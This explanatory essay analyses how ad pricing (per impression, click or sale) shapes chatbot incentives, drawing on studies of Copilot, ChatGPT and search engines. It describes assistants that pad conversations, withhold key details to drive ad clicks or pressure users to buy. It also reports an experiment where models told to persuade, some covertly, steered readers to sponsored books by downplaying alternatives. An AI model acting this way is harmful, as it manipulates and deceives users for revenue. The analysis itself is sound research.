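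The finished gate identified as many suitable turns as GPT-5 did with the same guidelines in its prompt, and its rate of wrongly allowed ads was 39% lower. In one case that GPT-5 got wrong, a user asked which shade of concealer would fit them, and the assistant explained undertones and asked for more details. GPT-5 would have allowed ads because the user was likely to buy concealer. The reviewers wanted none because the user was looking for advice, not a shop, and the finished gate also allowed none.

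Mentioning a product is therefore not always enough. In the earlier campground example, even naming specific businesses and linking to them was not enough. Zuo and colleagues did not test different replies to the same question, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The gate was trained on reviewers' judgments, not revenue. But if a company chose between answering models by revenue, it could favor a version that named more products and so passed the gate more often, even if the gate itself hadn't changed. Zuo and colleagues describe no such selection.

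A commercial subject can also make later turns eligible for ads. Microsoft Advertising has said that Copilot uses the whole session's conversation, not just the last prompt. In one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, a user asked about Christmas beach holidays and then added, "Anything not in the Caribbean." That sentence alone gives little reason to show an ad, but the system carried over the earlier request and searched for holidays in the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa.

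ChatGPT's replies can also affect its ads. When personalization is on, the information OpenAI may use to show ads includes the model's responses in the current chat. This affects which ads appear, but OpenAI has not described a gate like Microsoft's in as much detail.

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers' bids influence each successive token of the reply, with a penalty for straying too far from what the model would have written without ads. The researchers note that a product may become relevant only because the answer develops in a certain direction, so writing the answer can help create the opportunity for an ad. They tested the auction only in simulation. ChatGPT and Copilot keep ads outside the answer, so a product mention there can raise revenue even if no advertiser influenced the mention.

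Hosts can also make more prompts eligible for ads by defining sensitive topics narrowly. OpenAI excludes personal health, mental health and politics from advertising, yet Deda found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts and 28.76% of prompts about news and politics. These ads don't necessarily break the rules. For example, many of the news and politics prompts were about newspaper subscriptions.

Once a turn is eligible for an ad, the host still has to find one. Deda judged 14.35% of ChatGPT's ads to be no closer to the prompt than an ad picked at random. A question about dating apps brought up an ad for a clothing retailer. Under CPM, a host earns as much from a poor match as from a good one at the same price, which rewards it for filling the space with whatever ad is available. OpenAI's relevance weighting works against this incentive, and advertisers would too if they lowered their bids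 for poor matches.

### What the Copilot test measured

In Microsoft's 20-day A/B test on Copilot, revenue per mille rose 22% and coverage rose 74%. Zuo and colleagues define neither measure, so it is unclear what the results imply about revenue per ad.

In *DeepGen* (2022), Golobokov, Chai and colleagues at Microsoft used "revenue per mille" to mean revenue per thousand pages of search results. *Domain-Constrained Advertising Keyword Generation* (2019) also counts pages, and defines coverage as the share of pages with at least one ad. If the Copilot team used these definitions with turns in place of pages, the earlier estimate holds, and revenue per turn with an ad fell by about 30%.

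By contrast, *AMCAD* (2022), a paper on search ads at the shopping platform Taobao, measures revenue per thousand impressions. By that definition, Copilot's total ad revenue would have risen by a factor of about 1.22 × 1.74 = 2.12, if the number of turns and the number of ads per covered turn stayed the same. Microsoft's figure is more likely to be revenue per thousand turns, because the *DeepGen* definition comes from its own ad business and it would probably have reported a doubling of revenue more directly.

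The 30% fall is per turn with ads. The fall per ad is also 30% only if the old system put three ads on each turn with ads, as the new one does.

The result also depends on how advertisers paid. At a fixed price per impression and the same number of ads per covered turn, revenue would have risen 74%, as much as coverage did. But Copilot's advertisers probably pay mostly by the click, and the newly covered turns may have drawn fewer clicks. If so, wider coverage would be more profitable under CPM than it was in this test, at least until advertisers adjusted their bids.

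### More ads per turn

Adding a second ad below an answer requires no change to the answer and hardly any extra computing. Google already does this in AI Mode. Deda found ads on 29.45% of AI Mode prompts, close to ChatGPT's rate, but 71.1% of the AI Mode placements held two ads side by side. Across the same 50,006 prompts, AI Mode showed 25,243 ads (about 0.50 per prompt) and ChatGPT showed 12,974 (about 0.26 per prompt).

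At equal prices, AI Mode would earn nearly twice as much per prompt. Two ads share the user's attention, so advertisers might not pay full price for both. Still, OpenAI could probably gain more impressions, with less risk to answer quality, by expanding its tests of shared placements than by training ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

An ad counts as one impression each time it is shown, even if it contains several pictures. In the format that OpenAI is testing during image generation, a user may see multiple images from a single advertiser, which disappear when the requested image is ready. Under CPM, OpenAI would not earn more by taking longer to generate the image, because it would still have shown the ad once.

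### A tutor, a companion and a split answer

A good tutor may need ten turns to help a student understand fractions. Deda found ads on 14.18% of commercial education prompts. If that rate applied to the lesson, ten turns would carry 1.4 ads and earn about 4.3 cents, while serving them would cost 2 cents. An assistant that gave the answer in one turn would earn less. CPM rewards better teaching in this case, but it would also reward two unnecessary turns at the end, because OpenAI's impression count doesn't show how many turns the student needed.

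The 14.18% rate is probably too high for a lesson, because the study used commercial prompts. A gate like Copilot's should block ads on purely informational turns, and OpenAI shows no ads to students it identifies as under 18. Without ads, the ten turns would cost 2 cents and earn nothing.

If someone chats with an assistant for company and never reaches an eligible turn, a hundred turns cost the host 20 cents and bring in no ad revenue. CPM then gives the host no reason to prolong the conversation, but it does give the host a reason to bring up something the person could buy. The user might also become attached to the assistant and return later with questions about products. The host would then benefit from the earlier conversation through V, even though none of those hundred turns carried an ad.

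An assistant can also split one answer in two and offer the second half. If each turn has a 26% chance of an ad and half the users ask for the rest, the expected number of ads rises from 0.26 to 0.39, and revenue rises from 0.78 to 1.17 cents. The assistant also writes less text on average, because half the users never ask for the second half. If the full answer costs 0.75 cents to write, the split version costs about 0.56 cents, plus a little for processing the conversation again. The teaser endings that ChatGPT has sometimes used invite an extra turn in a similar way.

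The split can backfire if the product names that make the turn eligible are all in the second half. It also works only if the user has to reply. Two messages the assistant sends in a row belong to one turn, and they add an impression only if the host puts an ad below each.

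## Payment per click

Under CPC pricing, the host earns money only when someone clicks on an ad. In the potluck example, it can earn the same $3 per click whatever the reason for the click. The user may want what the ad offers, which is the only case that clearly helps them. They may also click because enticing wording drew them to a product they have no use for, because the chatbot's answer left out something they hope to find through the ad, or because they tapped it by accident on a phone.

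### The six assistants under CPC

| Assistant | Clicks per 100 conversations | Ad revenue per conversation | Serving cost | Left over, before V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 3 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Prolonging | 1 | 3 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Topic-adding | 2 | 6 cents | 1.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Click-seeking | 4 | 12 cents | 0.8 cents | 11.2 cents |
| Clarifying | 2 | 6 cents | 1.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
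| Pressing | 2 | 6 cents | 0.8 cents | 5.2 cents |

Prolonging the conversation doubled ad revenue under CPM, but it adds none under payment per click. A planner who wants the enchilada kit needs to click only once, so a second ad for it splits the same clicks between two impressions. The four extra turns still cost 0.8 cents, so the host is worse off than with the brief assistant. To cover that cost, clicks would have to rise from 1 to about 1.27 per hundred conversations, which could happen if some people notice the ad only the second time.

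A second topic brings up a second need, so the new ad gets the full 1% click rate. Someone who has settled the food, for example, may still want cups and plates. ChatGPT's advertisers have paid between $3 and $22 per click, so one click at the top of that range earns about as much as seven at the bottom. A host paid by the click might therefore earn more by steering the conversation toward one expensive topic than by adding several cheap ones.

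The clarifying assistant comes last under CPM, but under CPC it keeps more than twice as much as the brief assistant. Its questions about guests and diets help the system find an ad the planner wants. The pressing assistant urges the planner to buy and gets as many clicks in fewer turns.

The click-seeking assistant earns by far the most. It shows twice as many ads as the brief assistant and gets twice the click rate, because the planner is still missing something. Only one in 80 of its clicks leads to a sale, compared with one in 20 for the brief assistant.

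### Free answers that compete with ads

Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. They show free results beside paid ones and earn nothing from clicks on the free ones. Google's founders described the conflict in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), before Google relied on advertising. They noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better engine would have shown the homepage for free and might have lost the ad.

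Brin and Page expected ad-funded search engines to favor advertisers over users. But they saw a limit to this conflict, because some advertisers will always pay to win customers from a rival or to announce something new. Competition can even make a company advertise when the free result is good. *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising*, by Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues, describes companies that buy ads on their own brand names because competitors target those names.

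In *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines*, Taylor (2013) calls the conflict "revenue cannibalization" because good free results take clicks from the engine's own ads. In the model, which appears in full in Taylor's *Essays on New Internet Marketplaces*, a results page has one free link and one ad. The free link meets the user's need with probability p, which the engine can raise at no cost up to some technical limit. The ad meets the need with probability q. The engine earns b for a click on the ad and nothing for a click on the free link. Users know p and q from experience. Each click takes a little effort, so they try the better link first and stop once they have what they need.

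Suppose the free link meets a user's need with probability p, the ad meets it with probability q, and the engine earns b per ad click. If p is below q, everyone clicks the ad first and the engine earns b per user. If p is above q, everyone tries the free link first, and only the share whose need it doesn't meet, 1 − p, clicks the ad, so the engine earns (1 − p) × b per user. For example, if b is $3 and q is 40%, the engine earns $3 per user when p is 30%, $1.50 when p is 50%, and 30 cents when p is 90%. An engine without competitors therefore keeps its free results no better than its ads, unless searching is so much trouble that people would otherwise stay away.

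This changes when two engines compete. If both show the same ad and have free links worse than it, either engine can win all the users by making its free link slightly better than the other's. It loses no ad clicks by doing so, because people still try the ad first. Competition therefore pushes p up to at least q.

An engine that makes its free link better than its ad loses clicks on the ad. Suppose that on both engines the free link and the ad are equally likely to meet a user's need (p = q), that the engines split the users evenly, and that indifferent users click on the ad first. Each engine then earns b/2 per user in the market, where b is the payment per click. If one engine improves its free link slightly, it attracts all the users, but they try the free link first and only about 1 − q of them go on to the ad. The improvement raises the engine's earnings if 1 − q is more than 1/2, meaning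 that the ad meets the need less than half the time. If the ads are better than that, both engines can keep mediocre free results. With more engines, each has a smaller share of users to begin with and so gains more by attracting everyone. Free results can then stay mediocre only if q is at least 2/3 with three engines, or 4/5 with five.

There can also be a ceiling on the quality of free links. Suppose clicking a link takes the user effort s and switching to the other engine takes effort S. If the first free link fails, the user can try the ad for s or the rival's free link for S + s. The rival's link is the better choice once its chance of success, p, exceeds q × (S + s)/s, where q is the ad's chance of success. If q is 40% and S equals s, that happens at 80%. Above that level, an engine attracts people who then leave without trying its ad, so neither engine gains by going higher, even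 if it could reach 95% at no cost.

### A complete answer in a chatbot

ChatGPT puts its ad below the answer, so users normally read the answer first. In Taylor's model, a search engine can improve a poor free link without losing ad clicks, because users still start with the ad. In a chatbot, improving even a poor answer leaves fewer users with a reason to click. If p is the chance that the answer fully meets the user's need, that share is 1 − p. Raising p from 60% to 80% cuts it from 40% to 20%, so the host would need twice as many conversations to get the same number of clicks.

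The assistant has an incentive to hold back when its answer and the ad offer the same thing. A full recipe with cooking times leaves little reason to visit a recipe site. But someone planning a meal still needs the food after getting a complete menu, and a good menu may remind them to order enchiladas. The incentive should be strongest when the advertiser sells information or advice, which the assistant could give for free.

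How much a host can divert its users depends on their patience. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models a company that guides shoppers to two stores and can send some of them first to the one they like less. Those shoppers visit both stores, which earns the company more, but shoppers who find searching tiresome stop using its guidance. If shoppers' dislike of searching is uniformly distributed, diverting them is profitable whenever the less-liked store earns the company more per visit than the favorite. One of the paper's examples is fashion magazines. Readers mostly want the articles, but nearly all the profit comes from ads, so publishers scatter the articles among ads and hide the table of contents.

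A complete answer resembles the magazine article because it attracts users but earns no click revenue, so in this model a host paid only by the click always gains from some diversion. The model assumes that shoppers know how good the guidance is. If they couldn't observe it, Hagiu and Jullien argue, a company that promised good guidance would gain by secretly making it worse, so shoppers would have no reason to believe the promise. This is a serious problem for assistants, because people can't easily see what a chatbot left out. In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (2013), Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms that charge users for access have weaker reasons to divert them. By that reasoning, OpenAI should have less reason to divert users on the Go tier, where they pay a subscription and also see ads, than on the Free tier.

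Free results can also lower the price of a click. In *Search Engines* (White, 2013), shops in the free results compete with those that advertise, which can force the advertisers to cut their prices. The advertisers then make less on each sale, so they will pay less for an ad. If ChatGPT tells the planner that supermarket tortillas and a jar of sauce cost half as much as a kit, Heirloom Groceries may lose a sale or have to offer a discount, and either one lowers its bid.

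Ad matching can suffer for a similar reason. *Search Advertising* (De Cornière, 2013) shows that a search engine without competitors may prefer imprecise matching even when perfect matching is free. If the next ad is likely to be a poor fit, shoppers are more willing to accept a high price from the current seller. Sellers earn more, and the engine can charge them more per click. The engine can't make matching too poor, because some users give up on searching. Competition between engines weakens the incentive to match badly, but in the model it also raises the price of ads, part of which shoppers pay.

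An assistant that links to websites has another conflict of interest when those sites also sell ads. De Cornière and Taylor (2014), in *Integration and Search Engine Bias*, find that a search engine has a reason to steer people away from sites with many ads, because those sites give advertisers another chance to reach the same people, which lowers the price of the engine's own ads. Users dislike ads and may welcome some of this steering, but the engine can profit from steering them more than they want.

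### What happened when Google answered more questions itself

In 2011 Google added its own flight price comparison and Zagat restaurant ratings to its search results. Chiou (2016) found that for general searches, the flight service reduced clicks to competing travel agencies, while the restaurant ratings increased clicks. One explanation Chiou offers is that a price comparison serves the same purpose as a travel agency's site, whereas a rating makes people want to read more reviews.

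If chatbots follow the same pattern, some complete answers reduce clicks and others increase them. A host paid by the click would then profit from an assistant that explains which meal kits are good but leaves the prices to the ad.

In *Design of Search Engine Services*, Edelman and Lai (2013) used a natural experiment in which Google showed different results for similar searches. When Google's flight service appeared prominently, clicks on paid listings rose by more than half, and clicks on free listings fell by about the same number. The service seems to have displaced other free links more than ads. For a chatbot, this suggests that ad clicks depend on what surrounds the ad as well as on how complete the answer is. An assistant that gives a good summary but no links to shops leaves the ad as the easiest way to buy.

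### Why good answers can still pay

Users who get incomplete answers may go elsewhere. In the potluck example, the host keeps 11.2 cents per conversation with the click-seeking assistant and 4.8 cents with the clarifying one. If annoyed users of the click-seeking assistant come back four times a month and satisfied users of the clarifying one come back ten times, the host keeps 44.8 cents a month from each annoyed user and 48 cents from each satisfied one. The brief assistant would need just over five conversations for every one with the click-seeking assistant to earn the host as much.

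More use can also make each conversation more valuable. OODA Loop's *Competing in search* describes search as a virtuous circle in which good results attract users, and the engine uses their clicks to identify which results and ads work. Similarly, when people trust an assistant with the details of their plans, it can use those details to find a suitable ad.

Clicks are also rare. At a click rate of 1%, 99 of every 100 impressions earn nothing, yet the quality of the assistant's answers affects everyone who talks to it. A click-seeking assistant makes its answers worse for all its users in order to gain a few more clicks.

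The strength of this argument depends on how quickly people notice worse results. Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) point out that other search engines may be one click away, but habit, small switching costs and delays in noticing the decline weaken the competition. A chatbot that remembers its user's earlier conversations is probably harder to leave than a search engine.

### Ranking ads by bid and click rate

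Hosts that sell clicks usually multiply each bid by the ad's predicted click rate. If that rate is 1% for the enchilada kit and 0.5% for the cookware ad, the kit's $3 bid is worth 3 cents per impression and the cookware brand's $5 bid is worth 2.5 cents. The kit wins, and Heirloom Groceries still pays $2.50 per click.

This ranking favors relevant ads because people usually click on what suits them, and it makes irrelevant ads expensive to run. Slides from the American Antitrust Institute (2018) list other "dials" that search companies adjust, including minimum relevance thresholds, minimum prices per click and discounts for poor-quality clicks.

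*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) includes the value of the ad-free answer in an auction for ads that a model writes into its reply. An ad can enter only if the advertiser's bid per click is at least the value of the ad-free answer divided by the ad's relevance. If the auction values that answer at 60 cents, an ad with a relevance of 0.3 needs a bid of at least $2, and one with a relevance of 0.1 needs at least $6. If a better answer raises the value to 90 cents, the minimum bids rise to $3 and $9, which keeps out more weak ads. However, the host decides how much the ad-free answer is worth, and could set the value low to show more ads.

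Han and Dai assume that an ad's click rate is proportional to its relevance, but an ad can also attract more clicks by making people curious. Suppose 5% of the people who click on Heirloom's ad buy a kit, and each sale is worth $60 to the company, so a click is worth $3. Heirloom then changes its headline to "The one thing every potluck is missing." The same people click, along with an equal number of curious people who buy nothing. The click rate doubles to 2%, but a click is now worth only $1.50.

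If Heirloom cuts its bid to $1.50, the ad is still worth 2% × $1.50 = 3 cents per impression, and its rank doesn't change. If Heirloom keeps bidding $3, the ad counts as 6 cents and can beat one that more people would have found useful. The ranking goes wrong when bids don't adjust to the quality of the clicks. Adjusting them can take a while, since a hundred clicks produce only two or three sales at a conversion rate of 2.5%. Some advertisers have no reason to lower their bids, such as a website that shows its own ads to every visitor.

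A teasing headline on one ad doesn't by itself earn the host more, because the runner-up sets the price. With a 2% click rate, Heirloom pays only $1.25 per click to match the cookware ad's 2.5 cents, so the host still gets 2.5 cents per impression. The host earns more when people click more on every ad, including the runner-up's, which can happen if the chatbot's answer is incomplete or if the host writes teasing introductions for the ads. Under oCPC, the low conversion rate would lower the bids again. YouTube had a similar problem with clicks on videos and eventually stopped using clicks as its main measure of success.

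Accidental clicks cause the same problem even without teasing. If one impression in 500 leads to a mistaken tap, and the host charges $3 for it, the average impression earns an extra 0.6 cents, a fifth of the brief assistant's ad revenue. A host could get more of these taps by putting the ad close to the box where people type. It could also detect many of them, because the user returns to the chat right away. OpenAI charges only for valid clicks, but a refund rule for mistaken taps would work only if the host chose to look for them.

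### Which ads people say they would click

The ad placement that gets the most clicks can also differ from the one that satisfies users most. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made versions of 258 conversations with the same ad at the start of the assistant's answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. Annotators compared the versions in pairs, choosing both the one they preferred overall and the one whose ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one.

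When the ads had no label, annotators preferred them late in the answer but were most likely to click them at the end. When the ads were labeled "Sponsored", annotators preferred them at the end and were also most likely to click them there. A host that labels its ads and puts them below the answer, as OpenAI does, may therefore avoid a conflict between the position people prefer and the one that gets the most clicks. However, the annotators only said what they would do, and people who have to choose an ad may behave differently from people who can ignore it.

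Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading language models to make the same judgments. Swapping the order of the two versions changed at least 24% of each model's decisions. So a host or researcher without real click data can't safely rely on a chatbot to predict what people would click.

### A click score built without clicks

OpenAI and Microsoft can see which of their ads people click, but outside researchers can't, and there are no public click logs for ads written into a chatbot's reply. In July, Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a substitute for those logs in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*. Human ratings were little help because earlier annotators had disagreed widely about what they would click. Asking a language model to imagine different readers didn't work either, since the personality in the prompt barely changed its scores.

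They instead had a language model rate each ad from 1 to 5 on relevance, copy quality, novelty, credibility, urgency and warmth. They then calculated a click score for each of 30 simulated readers:

score = copy quality × (relevance ÷ 5) × (1 + 0.5 × m)

The value of m lies between −1 and 1 and depends on how well the ad suits the reader's personality. For example, readers who are open to new experiences respond more to novelty. An ad with a copy quality of 4 starts at 4 points if its relevance is 5 and at 0.8 if its relevance is 1. Personality can raise or lower that starting score by at most half. The team used the average score over the 30 readers as the ad's label and trained a small model to predict these labels from the user's question and the reply.

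The finished evaluator passed several tests. For 103 invented products, it always scored a relevant placement above an irrelevant one. Repeating the product's name and adding aggressive calls to action lowered the score. In a small test, replacing an ad with one for an unrelated product lowered the score in 11 of 14 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse on that test. Five people also judged which ad in each of 100 pairs was more likely to get a click, and the majority agreed with the evaluator on 92 pairs. None of these tests used actual clicks, and a score of 4 doesn't correspond to any known click rate.

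Turner-Smith and colleagues use the score to set prices. In their example, a bid of 1 buys one draft of a reply with the ad in it, a bid of 30 buys thirty drafts, and the host shows the draft with the highest score. One draft scores 3.48 on average, while the best of thirty scores 3.76. On the 0-to-1 scale used for pricing, this is a rise from 0.621 to 0.689, or 11%. The advertiser that bids 30 pays only 0.58 per click, because the price is based on the small improvement its higher bid brings.

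The score can also be used to choose among texts without an auction. A language model writes 15 replies to a question, each with the ad in it, and the evaluator picks the one expected to get the most clicks. A proposed next step is to train a model directly on the score.

Choosing replies this way would probably favor relevant products and polished copy. Urgency and novelty should have little effect on the average score, because the simulated readers' personalities vary around the population average and most of the adjustments cancel out. They would matter more if a host scored drafts for the person in the conversation. The host could then tell someone who responds to urgency that the offer ends tonight, and give someone else a calmer version.

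The click score also has no term for whether the reply answers the question. A draft that gives the cooking time and one that omits it can get the same score, so the evaluator could pick either. If a host retrained the evaluator on real clicks, and people clicked more often when the cooking time was missing, the incomplete draft would start to score higher, even if nobody had asked for incomplete answers.

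Training a model on the score would be riskier than using the score to choose among 15 drafts, because training can teach the model new phrasings that the evaluator overrates, while selection can only pick from what the model already writes. In ChatGPT, a separate model introduces the ad, so training could be limited to the introduction. In the format Turner-Smith and colleagues study, the ad is part of the reply, so training for clicks would also change the answer.

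## Payment per conversion

Under CPA pricing, the host earns money only from conversions. In the potluck example, Heirloom Groceries pays $60 for each sale.

Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-action ads inside ChatGPT* reported in May that selected advertisers could pay per action, and that the action could be a purchase, a sign-up or a click through to the advertiser's site. If a click counts as the action, cost-per-action pricing is the same as cost-per-click pricing. Other advertisers still pay per click or impression for their conversion campaigns.

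Click billing can reward much the same behavior as CPA, though. *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI was replacing two manual bid caps with average cost targets. If an advertiser's target is $60 per sale and the software meets it, OpenAI collects about $60 for every reported sale, even though it bills by the click.

### The six assistants under CPA

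| Assistant | Sales per 10,000 conversations | Ad revenue per conversation | Serving cost | Left over, before V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 5 | 3 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Prolonging | 5 | 3 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Topic-adding | 10 | 6 cents | 1.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Click-seeking | 5 | 3 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Clarifying | 20 | 12 cents | 1.2 cents | 10.8 cents |
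| Pressing | 20 | 12 cents | 0.8 cents | 11.2 cents |

Under CPA, the click-seeking assistant keeps no more than the brief one, although it keeps the most under both CPM and CPC. It gets four times as many clicks as the brief one, but the extra clicks come from people who wanted the missing cooking time, not the kit. CPA therefore removes most of the reward for incomplete answers. The reward can remain when the advertiser sells information, such as a recipe site that pays for sign-ups, because a missing detail can be a reason to subscribe.

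The clarifying and pressing assistants both earn 12 cents, so a host that looks only at ad revenue has no reason to choose helping users over pressuring them. Once the host also counts serving costs, pressuring them is slightly more profitable.

The host also gains by steering the user toward whatever pays the highest commission. If a caterer pays $300 per booking, its ad is worth more to the host than the kit's, even if only a third as many people book the caterer as buy the kit.

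### The case for charging by the sale

Ali Makhdoumi, a professor at Duke University who studies advertising in chatbots, argues that hosts should charge for conversions. Fuqua School of Business' *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations* quotes the main reason: "the whole conversation, not just a single keyword, influences the user's purchasing decisions." With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument has four premises:

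1. In a chatbot, the words that bring up an ad are a poor guide to whether the user will buy.
2. The whole conversation influences the purchase.
3. Recorded sales measure that influence.
4. A host that earns money from sales will use its influence in ways that are good for advertisers and users.

Makhdoumi states the first two conditions. The conclusion also depends on the others, because a host could influence purchases and still collect commissions on sales it did not cause, or make sales by misleading people.

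The first premise is plausible. Someone who types "wedding ring" into a search engine is probably shopping, and advertisers know roughly how many such clicks become sales. In a chat, the assistant may mention wedding rings and then steer the user away from them. This is a reason to predict sales from the conversation, but not necessarily to bill for them. oCPC already relies on such predictions while billing by the click.

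The advertising industry has mostly adopted this approach. In 2007 a Google vice president, Marissa Mayer, called pay-per-action advertising "the Holy Grail", but Google later dropped its program. Zhang and colleagues write that the most widely used arrangements are now oCPC and its impression-billed counterpart, which Google, Meta, TikTok and Taobao all use.

### How far an assistant can shift a purchase

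Strong experimental evidence shows that an assistant's words can influence a purchase. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments run in January and February with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

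Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which recommended books in a carousel with the sponsored ones first. The researchers varied what the model did beyond that:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
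| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of each person's guesses about promoted books that were right, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. If people bought their chosen books at the same rate with either assistant, a host earning a commission on each sponsored book sold would make about 2.3 times as much from the persuading assistant as from the neutral one. Under CPM, it would make the same from both.

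The labels and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to a drop of about 12 points. Even a 12-point drop would leave the labeled assistant far ahead of the neutral one.

The models rarely lied or used crude pressure. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and tied the books to the reader's tastes. They described the other books flatly or added caveats. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the model downplayed the others more, and this link was stronger than the one for praise of the sponsored books. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. Still, a rule that only banned phrases like "buy now" would miss most of what these models did.

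These results come from models instructed to sell, and nobody in the experiments spent their own money. They don't establish that CPA would lead a company to give such instructions. ChatGPT's current design, with a separate ad below the answer, is closer to the neutral chat. In another proposal that Makhdoumi worked on, ads appear inside the answer itself, and advertisers' bids "tilt" the model's choice of words, within a limit on how far the text may stray from the original reply. Payment per sale would reward persuasion more directly in that design, because the same words answer the user and sell the product.

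### Refunds, regret and repeat purchases

A host could try to distinguish help from pressure by charging only for purchases that the buyer keeps. Suppose customers return 5% of the kits they buy through the clarifying assistant and 25% of those they buy through the pressing one. The clarifying assistant then earns 11.4 cents per conversation and the pressing one 9 cents. The clarifying assistant costs 0.4 cents more to serve, so it is more profitable if its return rate is more than about 3.3 percentage points lower (0.4 ÷ 12).

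Returns are a rough signal. People can't send back an enchilada kit they have eaten, and many don't bother to return something cheap. Someone may return a shirt because it doesn't fit, whatever the assistant said.

In a test resembling a refund, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences were not significant. People whom the model had persuaded were therefore about as attached to their choice as everyone else. A host that paid back commissions on unwanted books would have had little reason to prefer the neutral assistant.

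This could mean the persuasion did little harm. The catalog came from lists of the decade's best books, and the search tool had already matched the options to each request, so a sponsored book may have suited the reader almost as well as the one they would otherwise have picked. Persuading people to buy a poor product might lead to many more returns.

The researchers then told participants about the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion versions, compared with 3.2 points in the neutral chat and an insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a 5-point drop is equivalent to roughly one in seven of them changing their mind. Some buyers do regret a choice they were persuaded to make, but in this experiment they did so only after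 someone explained what had happened. A host could ask a sample of buyers a month later whether they were glad they bought the product, but the answers would miss buyers who would regret the purchase only if they learned facts they never find out.

Repeat purchases take longer to measure but are harder to get by pressuring customers. If half of the clarifying assistant's buyers order a second kit and none of the pressing assistant's do, the host earns 18 cents per conversation with the clarifying assistant and 12 with the pressing one, provided it gets credit for the second order. The host often won't get that credit, because a satisfied customer can go straight to Heirloom's website. Heirloom would still know which customers came back and could bid more for conversations like theirs.

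If the host does get credit for repeat orders, it may collect commissions on sales to people who no longer need an ad. *The Impact of Performance-Based Advertising on the Prices of Advertised Goods* (Dellarocas, 2009) summarizes a model by Feng and Xie, which assumes that good firms have more repeat customers who click on an ad and buy something they would have bought anyway. Under that assumption, paying by performance wastes more money for good firms than for bad ones.

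### Longer conversations without more sales

The six-assistant example assumes that clarifying questions double both the click rate and the conversion rate. A live test gives some reason to doubt that they help sales this much. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) describes a shopping assistant from Gorgias, whose software answers about 200,000 shopper messages a day for thousands of online brands.

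The assistant has to decide when to recommend a product and when to ask a question. It searches the shop's catalog, gives the 50 best matches a relevance score, and converts the scores into shares (P) that add up to 1. It then calculates how evenly the scores are spread:

broadness = −Σ P × log P ÷ log 50

Broadness is 0 if one product has the entire score, about 0.59 if ten products share it equally, and 1 if all 50 do. The assistant recommends a product when broadness is below a threshold and asks one or two questions when it is above. It can therefore respond differently to the same request in different shops. For example, "nails" is vague in a store with hundreds of nail products but specific in a beauty shop that stocks only a few.

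Gorgias offers merchants three settings for the threshold, called educational, balanced and pushy, which it based on past searches. In those searches, the product the shopper went on to view was among the top ten results about 60% of the time when broadness was below 0.3, 40% when it was between 0.3 and 0.8, and 20% when it was above 0.8. The assistant would recommend something to the shopper with ten equal matches if the threshold were 0.8, but would ask a question first if it were 0.3.

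Jarboui and Memari compared this version with an older one in which a language model judged whether the shopper's request was clear. Conversations were longer with the new version. Sales rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the paper doesn't report its size or the number of shoppers.

The missing numbers make the result hard to interpret. If 5% of conversations end in a sale, detecting a rise to 5.5% takes about 30,000 conversations per version. If most of Gorgias's shops took part, it could collect that many within days, and the true effect was probably small. A test in only a few shops could have missed a useful improvement.

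Under CPA, the clarifying assistant's two extra turns cost 0.4 cents, so it has to raise sales by at least 13% over the brief assistant to cover that cost (0.4 ÷ 3). A host that bills by the impression might profit from the same questions without extra sales if the added turns carried ads. Gorgias does not sell ads in this assistant, but the team defined success as the number of exchanges per session, not sales.

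### Who makes the effort and who takes the risk

A sale depends on the host finding people who want the product and on the advertiser having a decent offer and a working checkout page. Hu, Shin and Tang (2016), in *Incentive Problems in Performance-Based Online Advertising Pricing*, model this division of work and find that CPA gives a host a stronger reason to raise the purchase rate than CPC does. This supports Makhdoumi's case as far as advertisers are concerned. The model does not separate effort that helps the buyer from effort that pressures them.

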